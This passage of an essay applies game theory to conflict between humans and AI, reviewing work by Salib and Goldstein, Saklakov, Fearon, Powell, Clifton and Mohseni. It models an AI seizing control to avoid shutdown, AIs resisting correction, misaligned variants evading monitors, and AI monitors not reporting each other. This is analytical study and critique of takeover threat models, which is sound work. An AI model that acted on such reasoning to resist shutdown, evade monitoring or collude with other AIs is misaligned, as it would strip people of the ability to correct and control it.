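If humans exploit the AIs, the AIs get 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so they obey. If the AIs obey, humans get 3500 by exploiting them and 3000 by leaving them alone, so humans exploit them. This outcome is the only equilibrium, and both sides do better in it than if they attacked each other. But humans are safe only as long as they keep exploiting the AIs. If they left the AIs alone, the AIs would get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by obeying.

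The equilibrium is also fragile because it depends on how much payoff the protections transfer from humans to AIs when humans act against AIs that don't fight back. Without protections, humans get 5000 in that case and the AIs get 0. The transfer has to be above 1000, or the AIs would rather attack than obey, and below 2000, or humans would rather ignore the AIs than exploit them. Salib and Goldstein use 1500.

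If a lone attack yields 3999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 3999 is more than 3000. But the transfer would have to be above 1000 and below 999, which is impossible, so no set of basic protections could produce a safe equilibrium.

Even where a suitable transfer exists, the AIs have reason to doubt that it will last. Whatever the AIs gain from the protections comes out of the humans' payoff, so humans are always tempted to revoke the protections. This is a commitment problem, which bargaining models study. If the AIs expect humans to revoke the protections, both sides return to the state of nature.

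### Trade as a reason not to attack

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, all of which corporations already have. Without contracts, a single sale has the same payoffs as the robots' prisoner's dilemma, with cheating in place of a lockout, so rational strangers would not make the deal.

With an enforceable contract, a court makes the cheat pay, and one-sided cheating leaves each party with 2 after legal costs:

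| | Seller delivers | Seller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

No court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court standing. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine, and keeping such a deal would then be the dominant strategy for both sides. The right to sue would protect AIs from buyers who threatened to destroy them unless they accepted bad terms, and property rights would let AIs keep what they earned. As an example of trade without secure property rights, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover their loans if a debtor went to prison.

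A payoff of 3 is tiny next to the 5000 from a lone attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 sales, each has earned 5001. Once they expect to trade at least that much, the choice between trading and attacking looks like this:

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

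Unlike basic protections, trade makes both sides richer, so humans have a reason of their own to keep respecting the AIs' rights. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. They expect the players to choose peace because both sides gain far more from it.

How much more depends on how long trade is likely to last. If a lifetime of trade is worth *V* to each side, attacking at the outset is the better choice when the chance that the other side does so exceeds (*V* − 5000)/(*V* − 4000). With 1,667 sales, this threshold is 1 in 1,001, so almost any doubt would justify an attack. It rises to one half with 2,000 sales and about 96 percent with 10,000. Repeated trade can therefore make peace very stable, but only if each side expects the trade to be worth much more than a successful attack.

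Salib and Goldstein also make a late attack less tempting than it might be, because in their model the payoffs from an attack replace everything the players have earned so far. A player that trades 1,000 times and then attacks its partner ends up with 5,000, not 8,000. This assumption is reasonable if war destroys accumulated wealth. But an attacker that could keep its earnings would only need to compare 5,000 with the value of future trade.

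The difference matters in the three-round example in their appendix. Each side earns 12 by trading in all three rounds and 10 by attacking a peaceful partner, so both keep trading. If an attacker could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, it would get 18 by attacking in the third. Salib and Goldstein do say elsewhere that lasting cooperation requires trade with no known last round, which is a standard condition in repeated-game theory.

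Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That is true only for patient players. With a discount factor of γ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.999, this comes to 3000, which is less than the 5000 from a lone attack. Trade is worth more only when γ is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, a player would have to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80 percent of the same payoff today. Many agents could be that patient. They would need less patience if sales were larger or more frequent, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements.

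The evidence from human societies is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. But peace may also encourage trade, so this correlation doesn't show which causes which. A randomised experiment, which avoids that problem, found that Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, the experiment measured votes, not violence, and in neither case could one side easily do without the other permanently.

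The rights might help even if they left the payoffs unchanged, because in a stag hunt each side needs to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still take all of an AI's work without paying for it. Because humans would be sacrificing something, this would be more convincing than a promise. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy, because humans who can't tell how capable an AI is will find it harder to reach a compromise with it.

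Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AI. They class a system as low-power if humans can reliably control it however much its interests conflict with theirs, and give GPT-4 as an example. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity and may need nothing from humans, so granting it rights would make no difference. Moderately powerful systems have some chance of winning a conflict but also something to lose. Salib and Goldstein think this middle range is wide, though trade can prevent conflict only while humans have something to offer.

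### An AI that fears only shutdown

In the state-of-nature matrix, the AIs attack out of both fear and greed. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, published in January, describes an AI with only one reason to seize control, which is to stop humans from switching it off. It earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. At each step, there is a probability *p* that humans shut it down for good. It can instead confront them at the start. Confrontation always succeeds, takes up the first step, costs *C*, and removes the risk of shutdown permanently. The values of the two options are:

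Cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Confronting: γ/(1 − γ) − *C*

Saklakov calls the second value minus the first the confrontation incentive. It is positive when *C* is below a threshold:

*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

The threshold therefore depends on the AI's patience and the chance of shutdown. When γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, cooperating is worth 50.25 and the threshold is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75. The AI would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe. When γ is 0.9 and *p* is 10 percent, it would give up only 3.74. When γ is 0.5 and *p* is 50 percent, the threshold is negative, so the AI would not confront humans even if it lost no reward by doing so.

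The last case is hard to reconcile with Saklakov's broader claim that almost any misaligned AI has a positive incentive to confront humans. That claim relies on Turner and colleagues' theorem about avoiding shutdown, which concerns agents that care about their average reward over the long run. Saklakov also shows that an aligned AI never confronts humans, but does so by assuming that it would lose more from confrontation than it could gain.

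The model also makes the strong assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that a failed takeover leads to immediate shutdown. With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1 percent, a takeover that succeeds with probability *s* is worth 99*s* − *C*, compared with 50.25 for cooperating. Even if the AI lost nothing by making the attempt (*C* = 0), it would need about a 51 percent chance of success to prefer a takeover. If it lost 10, it would need about a 61 percent chance.

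Saklakov then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI choose whether to cooperate or fight. If the confrontation incentive is zero or positive, Saklakov argues, humans will expect a takeover and strike first, so there is no stable peace. If it is negative, peace is an equilibrium, because the AI loses by fighting and humans lose a useful system by shutting it down. Even then, both sides may still attack if each expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.

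The problem with this argument is that Saklakov holds *p* fixed while humans choose whether to trust the AI. Humans who trusted it would not shut it down, so *p* would be 0. With γ at 0.99, cooperating would then be worth 100 to the AI and confronting 99 − *C*. For any γ, the AI's incentive to confront is −1 − *C*, because by fighting it would lose one step's reward plus whatever it loses in the takeover (*C*), and gain nothing. So peace is an equilibrium even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Saklakov notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have a stronger incentive to fight, but doesn't include this effect in the analysis.

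The AI would avoid confrontation only if it were almost certain that humans would not shut it down. With γ at 0.99 and a takeover that reduces its payoff by 10, the AI gains by confronting humans once the chance of shutdown exceeds about one in 800 per step. Humans might shut it down by mistake, change their minds or disagree among themselves. A developer that gave up the ability to switch off a system would also lose a way to correct it, which would be a serious loss if the system were misaligned.

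In Saklakov's model, an AI can take control of humans without any drive to control them. With the same goal, it leaves humans alone if there is no chance of shutdown but accepts large losses to seize power if the chance is 1 percent. The risk of shutdown leads to a takeover only if the AI is patient enough, the losses from a takeover are small enough, and success is likely enough to make fighting better than living with the risk. A credible promise not to switch the AI off would remove its reason to fight without changing its goal, though a developer who saw such a takeover might conclude that the AI needed different goals.

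## Bargaining instead of fighting, and what happens as one side grows stronger

In most of the previous section's games, each side could only attack or hold back. Neither could offer the other a slightly bigger share in return for peace, as real rivals often can. Suppose the two robots could compete for a ten-hour night on the charger in a contest of resetting codes. Robot A would win with probability 0.7, and the winner would get all ten hours. The contest would also drain both batteries, which is as bad as losing one hour of charging for A and an hour and a half for B. On average, fighting is then worth 7 − 1 = 6 hours to A and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 hours to B. Both would do better if they gave A seven hours and B three without a contest.

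The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight if this is so. Let the whole prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be what A and B lose by fighting, whoever wins. A prefers a deal to a fight if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers the deal if A's share is below *p* + *b*. With the robots' numbers, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85 of the night. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so a deal exists whenever fighting causes either side any loss.

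The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they can in most disputes, because states can add money or other issues to the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the sides can bargain even over a prize they can't divide, by holding a lottery for it. If only one robot can use the charger that night, they can draw lots, with a 0.7 chance for A. The draw is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while a fight is worth 0.6 to A and 0.15 to B. But this works only if the loser accepts the result.

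An agent that never fights can still benefit from being able to win. If A gets better at breaking codes and would now win a contest with probability 0.8, the range moves up to between 0.7 and 0.95. A can then expect about an extra hour a night without starting a contest, and B loses that hour.

### Secrets and bluffs

Two sides may fail to find a deal if both are optimistic about winning a fight. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and won't accept less. But Fearon doesn't think this explains much by itself. A rational agent knows that its rival may have information it lacks, so it should distrust its own optimism, and the two could share what they know and find a deal. We still need to explain why they don't.

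Fearon's answer is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A knows only that a contest would cost B either 0.05 or 0.25, with equal probability, and A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. If A demands 0.75 of the night, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.95, B accepts only if its cost is high, so A has an even chance of getting 0.95 or a fight worth 0.6 to it. That averages 0.775, which is more than 0.75, so A demands 0.95 and the robots fight half the time. Asking B about its cost first wouldn't help, because B would claim a low cost either way to get a better offer.

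Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. Simply announcing these advantages would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

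### Promises that don't survive a shift in power

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side will have a reason to break it. This is the commitment problem that made the AIs doubt their legal protections in the previous section. It can arise when whoever strikes first gains an advantage. Suppose robot A would win with probability 0.85 if it started the contest and 0.55 if B did. To stop A from starting one, a deal must give A at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. To stop B, it must give A no more than 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.7, so no split can stop both.

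Fearon doubts that advantages this large are common, and thinks they more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals. He is also sceptical that stag hunts explain war. He finds it far-fetched that two states could not settle the matter by talking if each preferred peace as long as the other kept it. This fairly challenges the view that fear alone leads to attack, although talking helps less when each side suspects that the other would gain from a one-sided attack.

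A change in relative strength can also prevent a deal. Suppose fighting destroys 20 percent of everything the two sides could ever divide. B would win a fight now with probability 0.7, but A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.3 to 0.6.

1. By fighting now, B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each future period's resources.
2. Once A is stronger, it could get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by fighting, so it will accept no less than that.
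3. B can then keep at most 0.52, which is less than 0.56. If B is patient enough, it fights now, even if A offers it everything in the meantime.

Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave B 0.6 and A 0.4. A would gladly promise this today, when fighting is worth only 0.24 to it, but would have no reason to keep the promise later. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, whereas Hobbes's people attack because they expect to be attacked.

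Powell shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of commitment problem. War follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. In the example, A's fighting value rises by 0.24, which is more than the surplus of 0.2. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, its fighting value would rise by 0.16, and peace would be possible.

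Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars better than hidden information does. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination well, yet many such wars continue. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted.

### Would humans and AI fail to agree?

Goldstein (2026), Salib's co-author, applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability, and argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely there. An AI system's test scores can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. No such war has happened before, weapons that kill people may not damage software, and developers can't easily tell how a trained system will pursue its goals.

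Goldstein recognises that none of this is enough, because two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds, and so adds three points. AIs may analyse evidence differently from people, people may be overconfident because they can't imagine AIs as anything but servants, and bluffs work better when abilities are hard to measure. The last point fits Fearon's theory best. Overconfidence may be a danger, but it doesn't fit easily with Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides play their best strategies.

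The argument about shifting power is stronger. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve one another. Some of the things the two sides would bargain over also affect the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, and humans would be weakened if they let AIs improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would shift some power to AIs.

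Such a shift is more likely to lead to war when fighting would destroy less. In Powell's model with very patient players, if fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the stronger side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). When *d* is 5 percent, a rise of just over 5 percentage points is enough. When *d* is half or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability can't increase by more than 1. So humans have little reason to fight an AI that is growing stronger if the war would ruin their own cities and power grids. They have much more reason to shut it down early, while doing so destroys little, and the AI can anticipate this.

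Goldstein also fears that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often spared each other's civilians or stopped at a river, because both could recognise the limit and both had something to lose by crossing it. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt:

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
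| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

With these numbers, a side does better by choosing total war if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to choose it. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, slowing the growth of those abilities, trading more with AIs, and giving them a territory such as Antarctica to create a border both sides could respect.

### Could more capable agents do better?

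Agents that could prove their intentions and bind themselves to promises would avoid many of these failures. Clifton considers this possibility for AI systems in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). Two AIs might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the AIs need to reach a deal. Each side could then learn its true chance of winning without exposing a secret weapon. The AIs might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

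Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors or examine one another. Building a more transparent successor may take so long that an AI falls behind its rivals. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to check that they have disclosed everything.

Stronger commitments can even cause conflict. Suppose robot A binds itself to accept no less than 0.8 of the night, and B, not knowing this, binds itself to accept no less than 0.3. Each robot would have preferred meeting the other's demand to fighting, but the demands add up to 1.1 and neither robot can back down, so they fight. Clifton suggests that agents could reduce this risk by committing in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first commitments clash.

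Some agents may also want to harm others for its own sake. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to see no downside to conflict, but even mild spite narrows the range of deals. If robot A enjoyed B's losses enough to cancel out its own loss of 0.1 from fighting, it would demand at least 0.7 instead of 0.6. Training that rewards an AI for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could select for spite. Spite is a base drive on the second reading, though wanting to harm others differs from wanting to control them.

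This optimism also applies less to people than to AIs, because a government can't copy itself for inspection or rebuild itself to carry out a treaty. If AIs learn to make binding deals before humans can join in, they may make them only with each other.

### When peace leaves one side worse off

In the online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argued for letting AIs own property and make contracts. In the discussion that followed, Barnett cited Fearon's work as evidence that agents with different values need not fight. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that a deal made to avoid a fight may amount to extortion, and imagined AIs growing so strong that they offered people only a painless death in return for not resisting.

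Fearon's formula shows how this can happen. If A has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose only the equivalent of 0.5 percent of the prize by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than 98.5 percent. B can hope for at most 1.5 percent, even in a peaceful deal. Barnett answered that even in cases of extortion, people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger.

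Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests that claim. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Here it means that humans and AI each do better than they would without the other. Mohseni therefore compares a peaceful bargain with the world before AI, rather than with war as Goldstein does.

A party's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, and bargaining guarantees it no more than this. For humans, the disagreement point can be worse than life before AI, because without a deal there may be a war, or AIs may outbid people for land, energy and materials. People would then accept terms that are better than no deal, even if those terms left them worse off than they were before AI.

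Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans and AI, treating each as a single party. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The humans' share of the resources |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI |
| κ | Capability: how much the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without human help |
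| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal |
| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans lose if bargaining fails |

In Mohseni's calculations, the humans' payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* is how productive the resources are. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. To do as well now, they need *sx* to equal 1, which means a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive, humans need a quarter of them.

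The AI also needs people to have a minimum share, so that their labour, institutions and infrastructure keep working. If they have it, the AI's output is κ(1 − *x*), and otherwise it is only θκ(1 − *x*). The AI's payoff is this output multiplied by 1 − α, plus the humans' payoff multiplied by α.

### How long exchange can be enough

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all, so α is 0. If it works with humans and leaves them a share *x*, it gets κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and does without them, it gets θκ. It therefore gains from working with them only if

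κ(1 − *x*) > θκ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

Humans need a share greater than 1/*s* to be better off than before AI, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only if 1/*s* is less than 1 − θ. If *s* is 4, independence (θ) must be below 0.75. The minimum share that keeps human society working must also be less than 1 − θ.

If the AI's independence is 0.6, for example, any human share between 25 and 40 percent benefits both sides. If its independence is 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 percent, so humans can't get the 25 percent they need.

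Capability, κ, cancels out of the inequality. An AI that is a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it would also achieve a thousand times as much alone, so it gives up the same fraction of the resources in return for help. The inequality depends instead on whether the AI can replace what people do. Mohseni expects independence to rise with capability, for instance once robots can make chips without people, but this is an assumption, not a result of the model. If new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, the AI might never become fully independent.

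Even when a deal could benefit both sides, humans may get one that leaves them worse off than before AI. Suppose the AI depends on humans completely (θ = 0), has nearly all the bargaining power, and would need to leave them only 5 percent of the resources to keep their economy running. If humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare when bargaining fails, the AI can offer them just enough to keep the other half, which is about 9.5 percent of the resources when *s* is 4. The humans accept without a fight and end up half as well off as before.

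Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62.3 percent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off even if the AI didn't care about people, but the bargain they reached did so in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, so they aren't estimates of what will happen. In the model, though, one side can be needed by the other and still get a poor deal.

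In the model, power is also useful to an agent that prefers peace. The AI keeps more whenever δ is higher, because people who would lose more without a deal accept worse terms. So an AI with no wish to control anyone could still benefit from being able to cut off people's energy or land, even if it never did so. This supports treating control as a base drive on the first reading, as an instrumental goal. If the AI could make people permanently dependent on it in this way, it would dominate them without attacking.

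Humans can also gain leverage by being able to impose losses on the AI. Suppose they could destroy a fifth of what the AI would otherwise produce. An AI with an independence of 0.9 would then give humans up to 30 percent of the resources to avoid this, instead of 10 percent, and they could get the quarter they need. But this AI would still do better if there were no humans, so Mohseni doesn't count the arrangement as mutualism. A threat to destroy a fixed amount also becomes weaker as the AI grows more capable, since 20 units is a fifth of its output if it produces 100 but only a fiftieth if it produces 1,000.

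### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from people, it leaves them better off than before only if it cares about them. Mohseni proves that, whatever the balance of bargaining power, the weight it gives to human welfare must be at least

α ≥ κ*h*/(κ*h* + 0.63)

where *h* is the share humans need and 0.63 is their payoff before AI. The AI gives up κ*h* of its own output so that people can have 0.63. With *h* at one quarter, α must be at least 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. But for any fixed units, the required alignment approaches 1 as κ*h* grows without limit.

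That last step depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. As the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources has to become ever more valuable to it, compared with what the same unit is worth to people who have just enough to match their old lives. If human productivity instead rises as fast as AI capability, so that *s* goes from 4 to 400 as κ goes from 10 to 1,000, humans end up needing only 0.25% of the resources. An AI with all the bargaining power would then need an α of about 0.87 at both levels of capability.

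The other main conclusions hold whether or not the AI's goals are insatiable. Exchange stops being enough as the AI becomes independent, and humans get a smaller share as the AI gains independence or bargaining power, or as humans have more to lose if bargaining fails. But even a "satiable" AI in this model, one whose goal is worth a bounded amount, always prefers slightly more resources to slightly fewer. The model doesn't cover an AI that has everything it wants and would lose nothing by leaving people alone.

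Powell's problem returns in the period before the AI becomes independent. If humans can still halt the AI's development and keep their current deal, they will do so when they expect a worse deal later. They will halt even when some later deal would be better for both sides, because the AI can't promise to honour that better deal. Mohseni worked through one example with many possible futures. With no alignment, humans halted wastefully in 65 percent of them. This rose to 86 percent when alignment (α) was 0.8, fell to 43 percent at 0.99, and reached zero at 0.998. Moderate alignment led to more wasteful halting because it gave humans a better deal in the first period, so they had more to lose by going on. A device that bound the AI to future terms would remove the problem, and humans would be in a better position to demand one while the AI still needed them.

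### Which AI systems spread

So far, the AI's values have stayed fixed. But people copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni asks what happens if the variants that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose an aligned variant leaves 10 percent of its resources to humans and keeps 90 percent. A misaligned variant leaves nothing, but monitors catch it with some probability and take away part of what it has. The expected sanction is the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction lost:

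| Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected sanction | Misaligned variant keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 85% | The aligned variant keeps more, so misaligned variants die out |
| 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 92.5% | The misaligned variant keeps more and spreads |

Less aligned variants therefore spread unless the expected sanction is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to humans. The larger that share is, the harder this condition is to meet. If aligned variants left humans 20 percent, the first row's sanction would no longer be enough.

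The result is more fragile if AIs do the monitoring, because misaligned variants don't report one another. With the numbers in the first row, detection starts at 50 percent but falls as misaligned variants become more common. When they make up a third of the population, the expected sanction is 10 percent. They take over if their share is above a third and die out if it is below.

An AI variant that leaves people with nothing may have more resources for making copies, even if it doesn't want to control people or to spread. But the result assumes that keeping resources makes a variant spread. Developers and customers currently decide which systems to copy, and they may prefer systems that treat people well. Mohseni counts their choices as sanctions, including retiring a system or no longer using it. In practice, these sanctions depend on developers and customers recognising a system that keeps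 too much, and losing enough by using it to want to stop.

A single well-aligned AI isn't enough to protect people either. If several AIs care about human welfare, each would prefer that the others provide the resources for it, and the more generous ones grow more slowly. In Mohseni's model, if even one AI with its own resources cares too little about human welfare, the human share eventually falls to what people need to live as well as they used to, or lower.

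### Would people still have something to offer?

Economists often argue that trade can benefit both partners even when one is better at everything, an idea called comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith applies it to AI, arguing that if computing power is limited, there may still be well-paid work for people because AIs are busy with something more valuable. Mohseni accepts that people might always add something. But if the AI's independence is 0.9, human help adds only 10 percent of its output, while people in the example need 25 percent of the resources. Smith notes an exception to his own argument. If energy can be turned into more computing power, starving people to make more AI might be profitable.

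Competition among AIs would increase what people get for their help, but only up to what that help is worth, which is still 1 − θ. But if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, competition makes them accept less and less until each gets only its disagreement point. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of the population controls the computing power. Even if the AI cares about no one, that group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs an AI with an α of 0.81 to be better off when independence is only 0.5. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose.

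Barnett objects that people will be safer as they become less important. As they lose influence, harming them gets easier, but there is also less reason to do it. Few people today see hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to their plans. Barnett also expects people to be cheap to support in a much richer economy. Mohseni agrees that people would be no worse off than before if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. The AI would have no partnership with them, but δ would be 0.

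The disagreement is about whether the AI would want what people have. An AI with an insatiable goal would want their land and energy even if it was not hostile to them. The hunter-gatherer comparison supports Mohseni as much as Barnett, because many such peoples lost their land to farmers and settlers who wanted it for other purposes. But if a small part of a very large economy can satisfy the AIs' goals, Barnett is right that supporting people would require only a small sacrifice.

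Mohseni adds that people may want more than material comfort. Suppose they care equally about what they consume and about being able to correct the AI. Suppose also that the AI has all the bargaining power and would achieve its goal completely if it were never corrected. If correction would interfere with that goal half the time, the AI accepts it only if α, which measures how much the AI cares about people, is at least one half. If correction would interfere only a tenth of the time, one sixth is enough. So the more effective oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. This result holds even if the AI's goal is satiable, and it is the main reason we can't conclude that the AI would accommodate people just because their material needs take few resources to meet.

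Laws might protect people even after they stop being useful to AIs. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the most important thing is a law that everyone accepts, under which people could live on income from what they own. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs trade also relies on legal institutions. Mohseni replies that once humans can neither offer the AI much nor harm it, someone else has to enforce these laws. If another AI enforces them, people depend on how much that AI cares about them, and if the laws are built into the AI itself, they are a form of alignment.

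This reply overlooks the possibility that an AI might enforce people's property rights without caring about people, because it relies on the same rules to protect its own property from other AIs. Barnett similarly suggests that today's AIs may want a norm against harming weaker agents because they expect newer systems to overtake them. Most of Mohseni's results leave out such reasons because they treat the AI side as a single party. These reasons would protect people only as long as AIs could not easily agree on rules that covered themselves and excluded humans.

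## Controlling an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the bargaining models, each side's share depended on what it could do if talks failed. An agent no stronger than its rival can also gain control over it through how it responds to the rival's earlier moves, provided they keep meeting. Suppose the two robots play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section every night, without knowing which night will be the last. A robot still gets 3 if both share, 1 if both attempt a lockout, 5 if it locks out a rival that shares, and 0 if it shares and is locked out.

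### What repetition makes possible

Suppose each robot shares until the other attempts a lockout, and from then on attempts a lockout every night. If its rival follows this plan, a robot with a discount rate of γ can expect:

Sharing every night: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

Locking the rival out tonight: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Sharing is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2. So if both robots give each night at least half the weight of the night before, they can keep sharing without a contract or a court.

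The folk theorem generalises this result. If the players are patient enough, a Nash equilibrium can yield almost any pair of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. Here a robot can guarantee itself an average payoff of 1 by attempting a lockout every night.

The theorem's weakness is that it allows many equilibria and doesn't predict which one the robots will reach. Suppose B shares every night, A shares only every other night, and both respond to any departure from this pattern with permanent lockouts. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 a night after a departure, so the pattern is an equilibrium if γ is above about 0.84. Equal sharing and permanent lockout are equilibria too.

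### How one player can set the terms

B accepts the lopsided pattern only because it expects A to punish any departure from it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that A can also fix the relation between the two robots' average scores, whatever B does. A needs to remember only the previous round, and B can't escape the relation by remembering more.

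A strategy of this kind consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson call the strategies that fix a linear relation between the scores "zero-determinant" strategies, after a step in their proof. Some of them let A hold B's average at any level A chooses between 1 and 3, although A can't fix its own average in this way. Others are extortion strategies. They make A's surplus, meaning the amount by which its average exceeds 1, a fixed multiple of B's. With an extortion factor of 3, the relation is

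A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1)

One strategy that enforces this relation cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0:

| Previous round | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus minus 3 × B's | Probability that A cooperates next | Change in A's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only A cooperates | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
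| Only B cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the new probability minus 1 if A has just cooperated, or minus 0 if it has just defected. In every row it equals the fourth column divided by 26. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) used this property to give a simple proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. A's probability of cooperating has to stay between 0 and 1, so it can't rise or fall without limit, and over a long game the changes in the last column average zero. The numbers in the fourth column must therefore average zero too, which means that A's average surplus is three times B's. B's moves affect how often each row comes up, but not this result.

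Now suppose B always cooperates, so that only the first and third rows come up. If A cooperates in a fraction *c* of the rounds, then

*c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 7/11

A's average: 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73

B's average: 3 × 7/11 + 0 × 4/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91

No other strategy gets B more than this. If B cooperates less, it may reduce A's surplus, but it also reduces its own, and if it never cooperates, both robots score 1. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against an opponent that kept making small changes to raise its own score. In all ten runs they show, those changes raised the extortioner's score to its maximum, 3.94, while the opponent got 1.59. But as the factor grows, B has less reason to cooperate, because A's best score approaches 4.33 while B's approaches 1.

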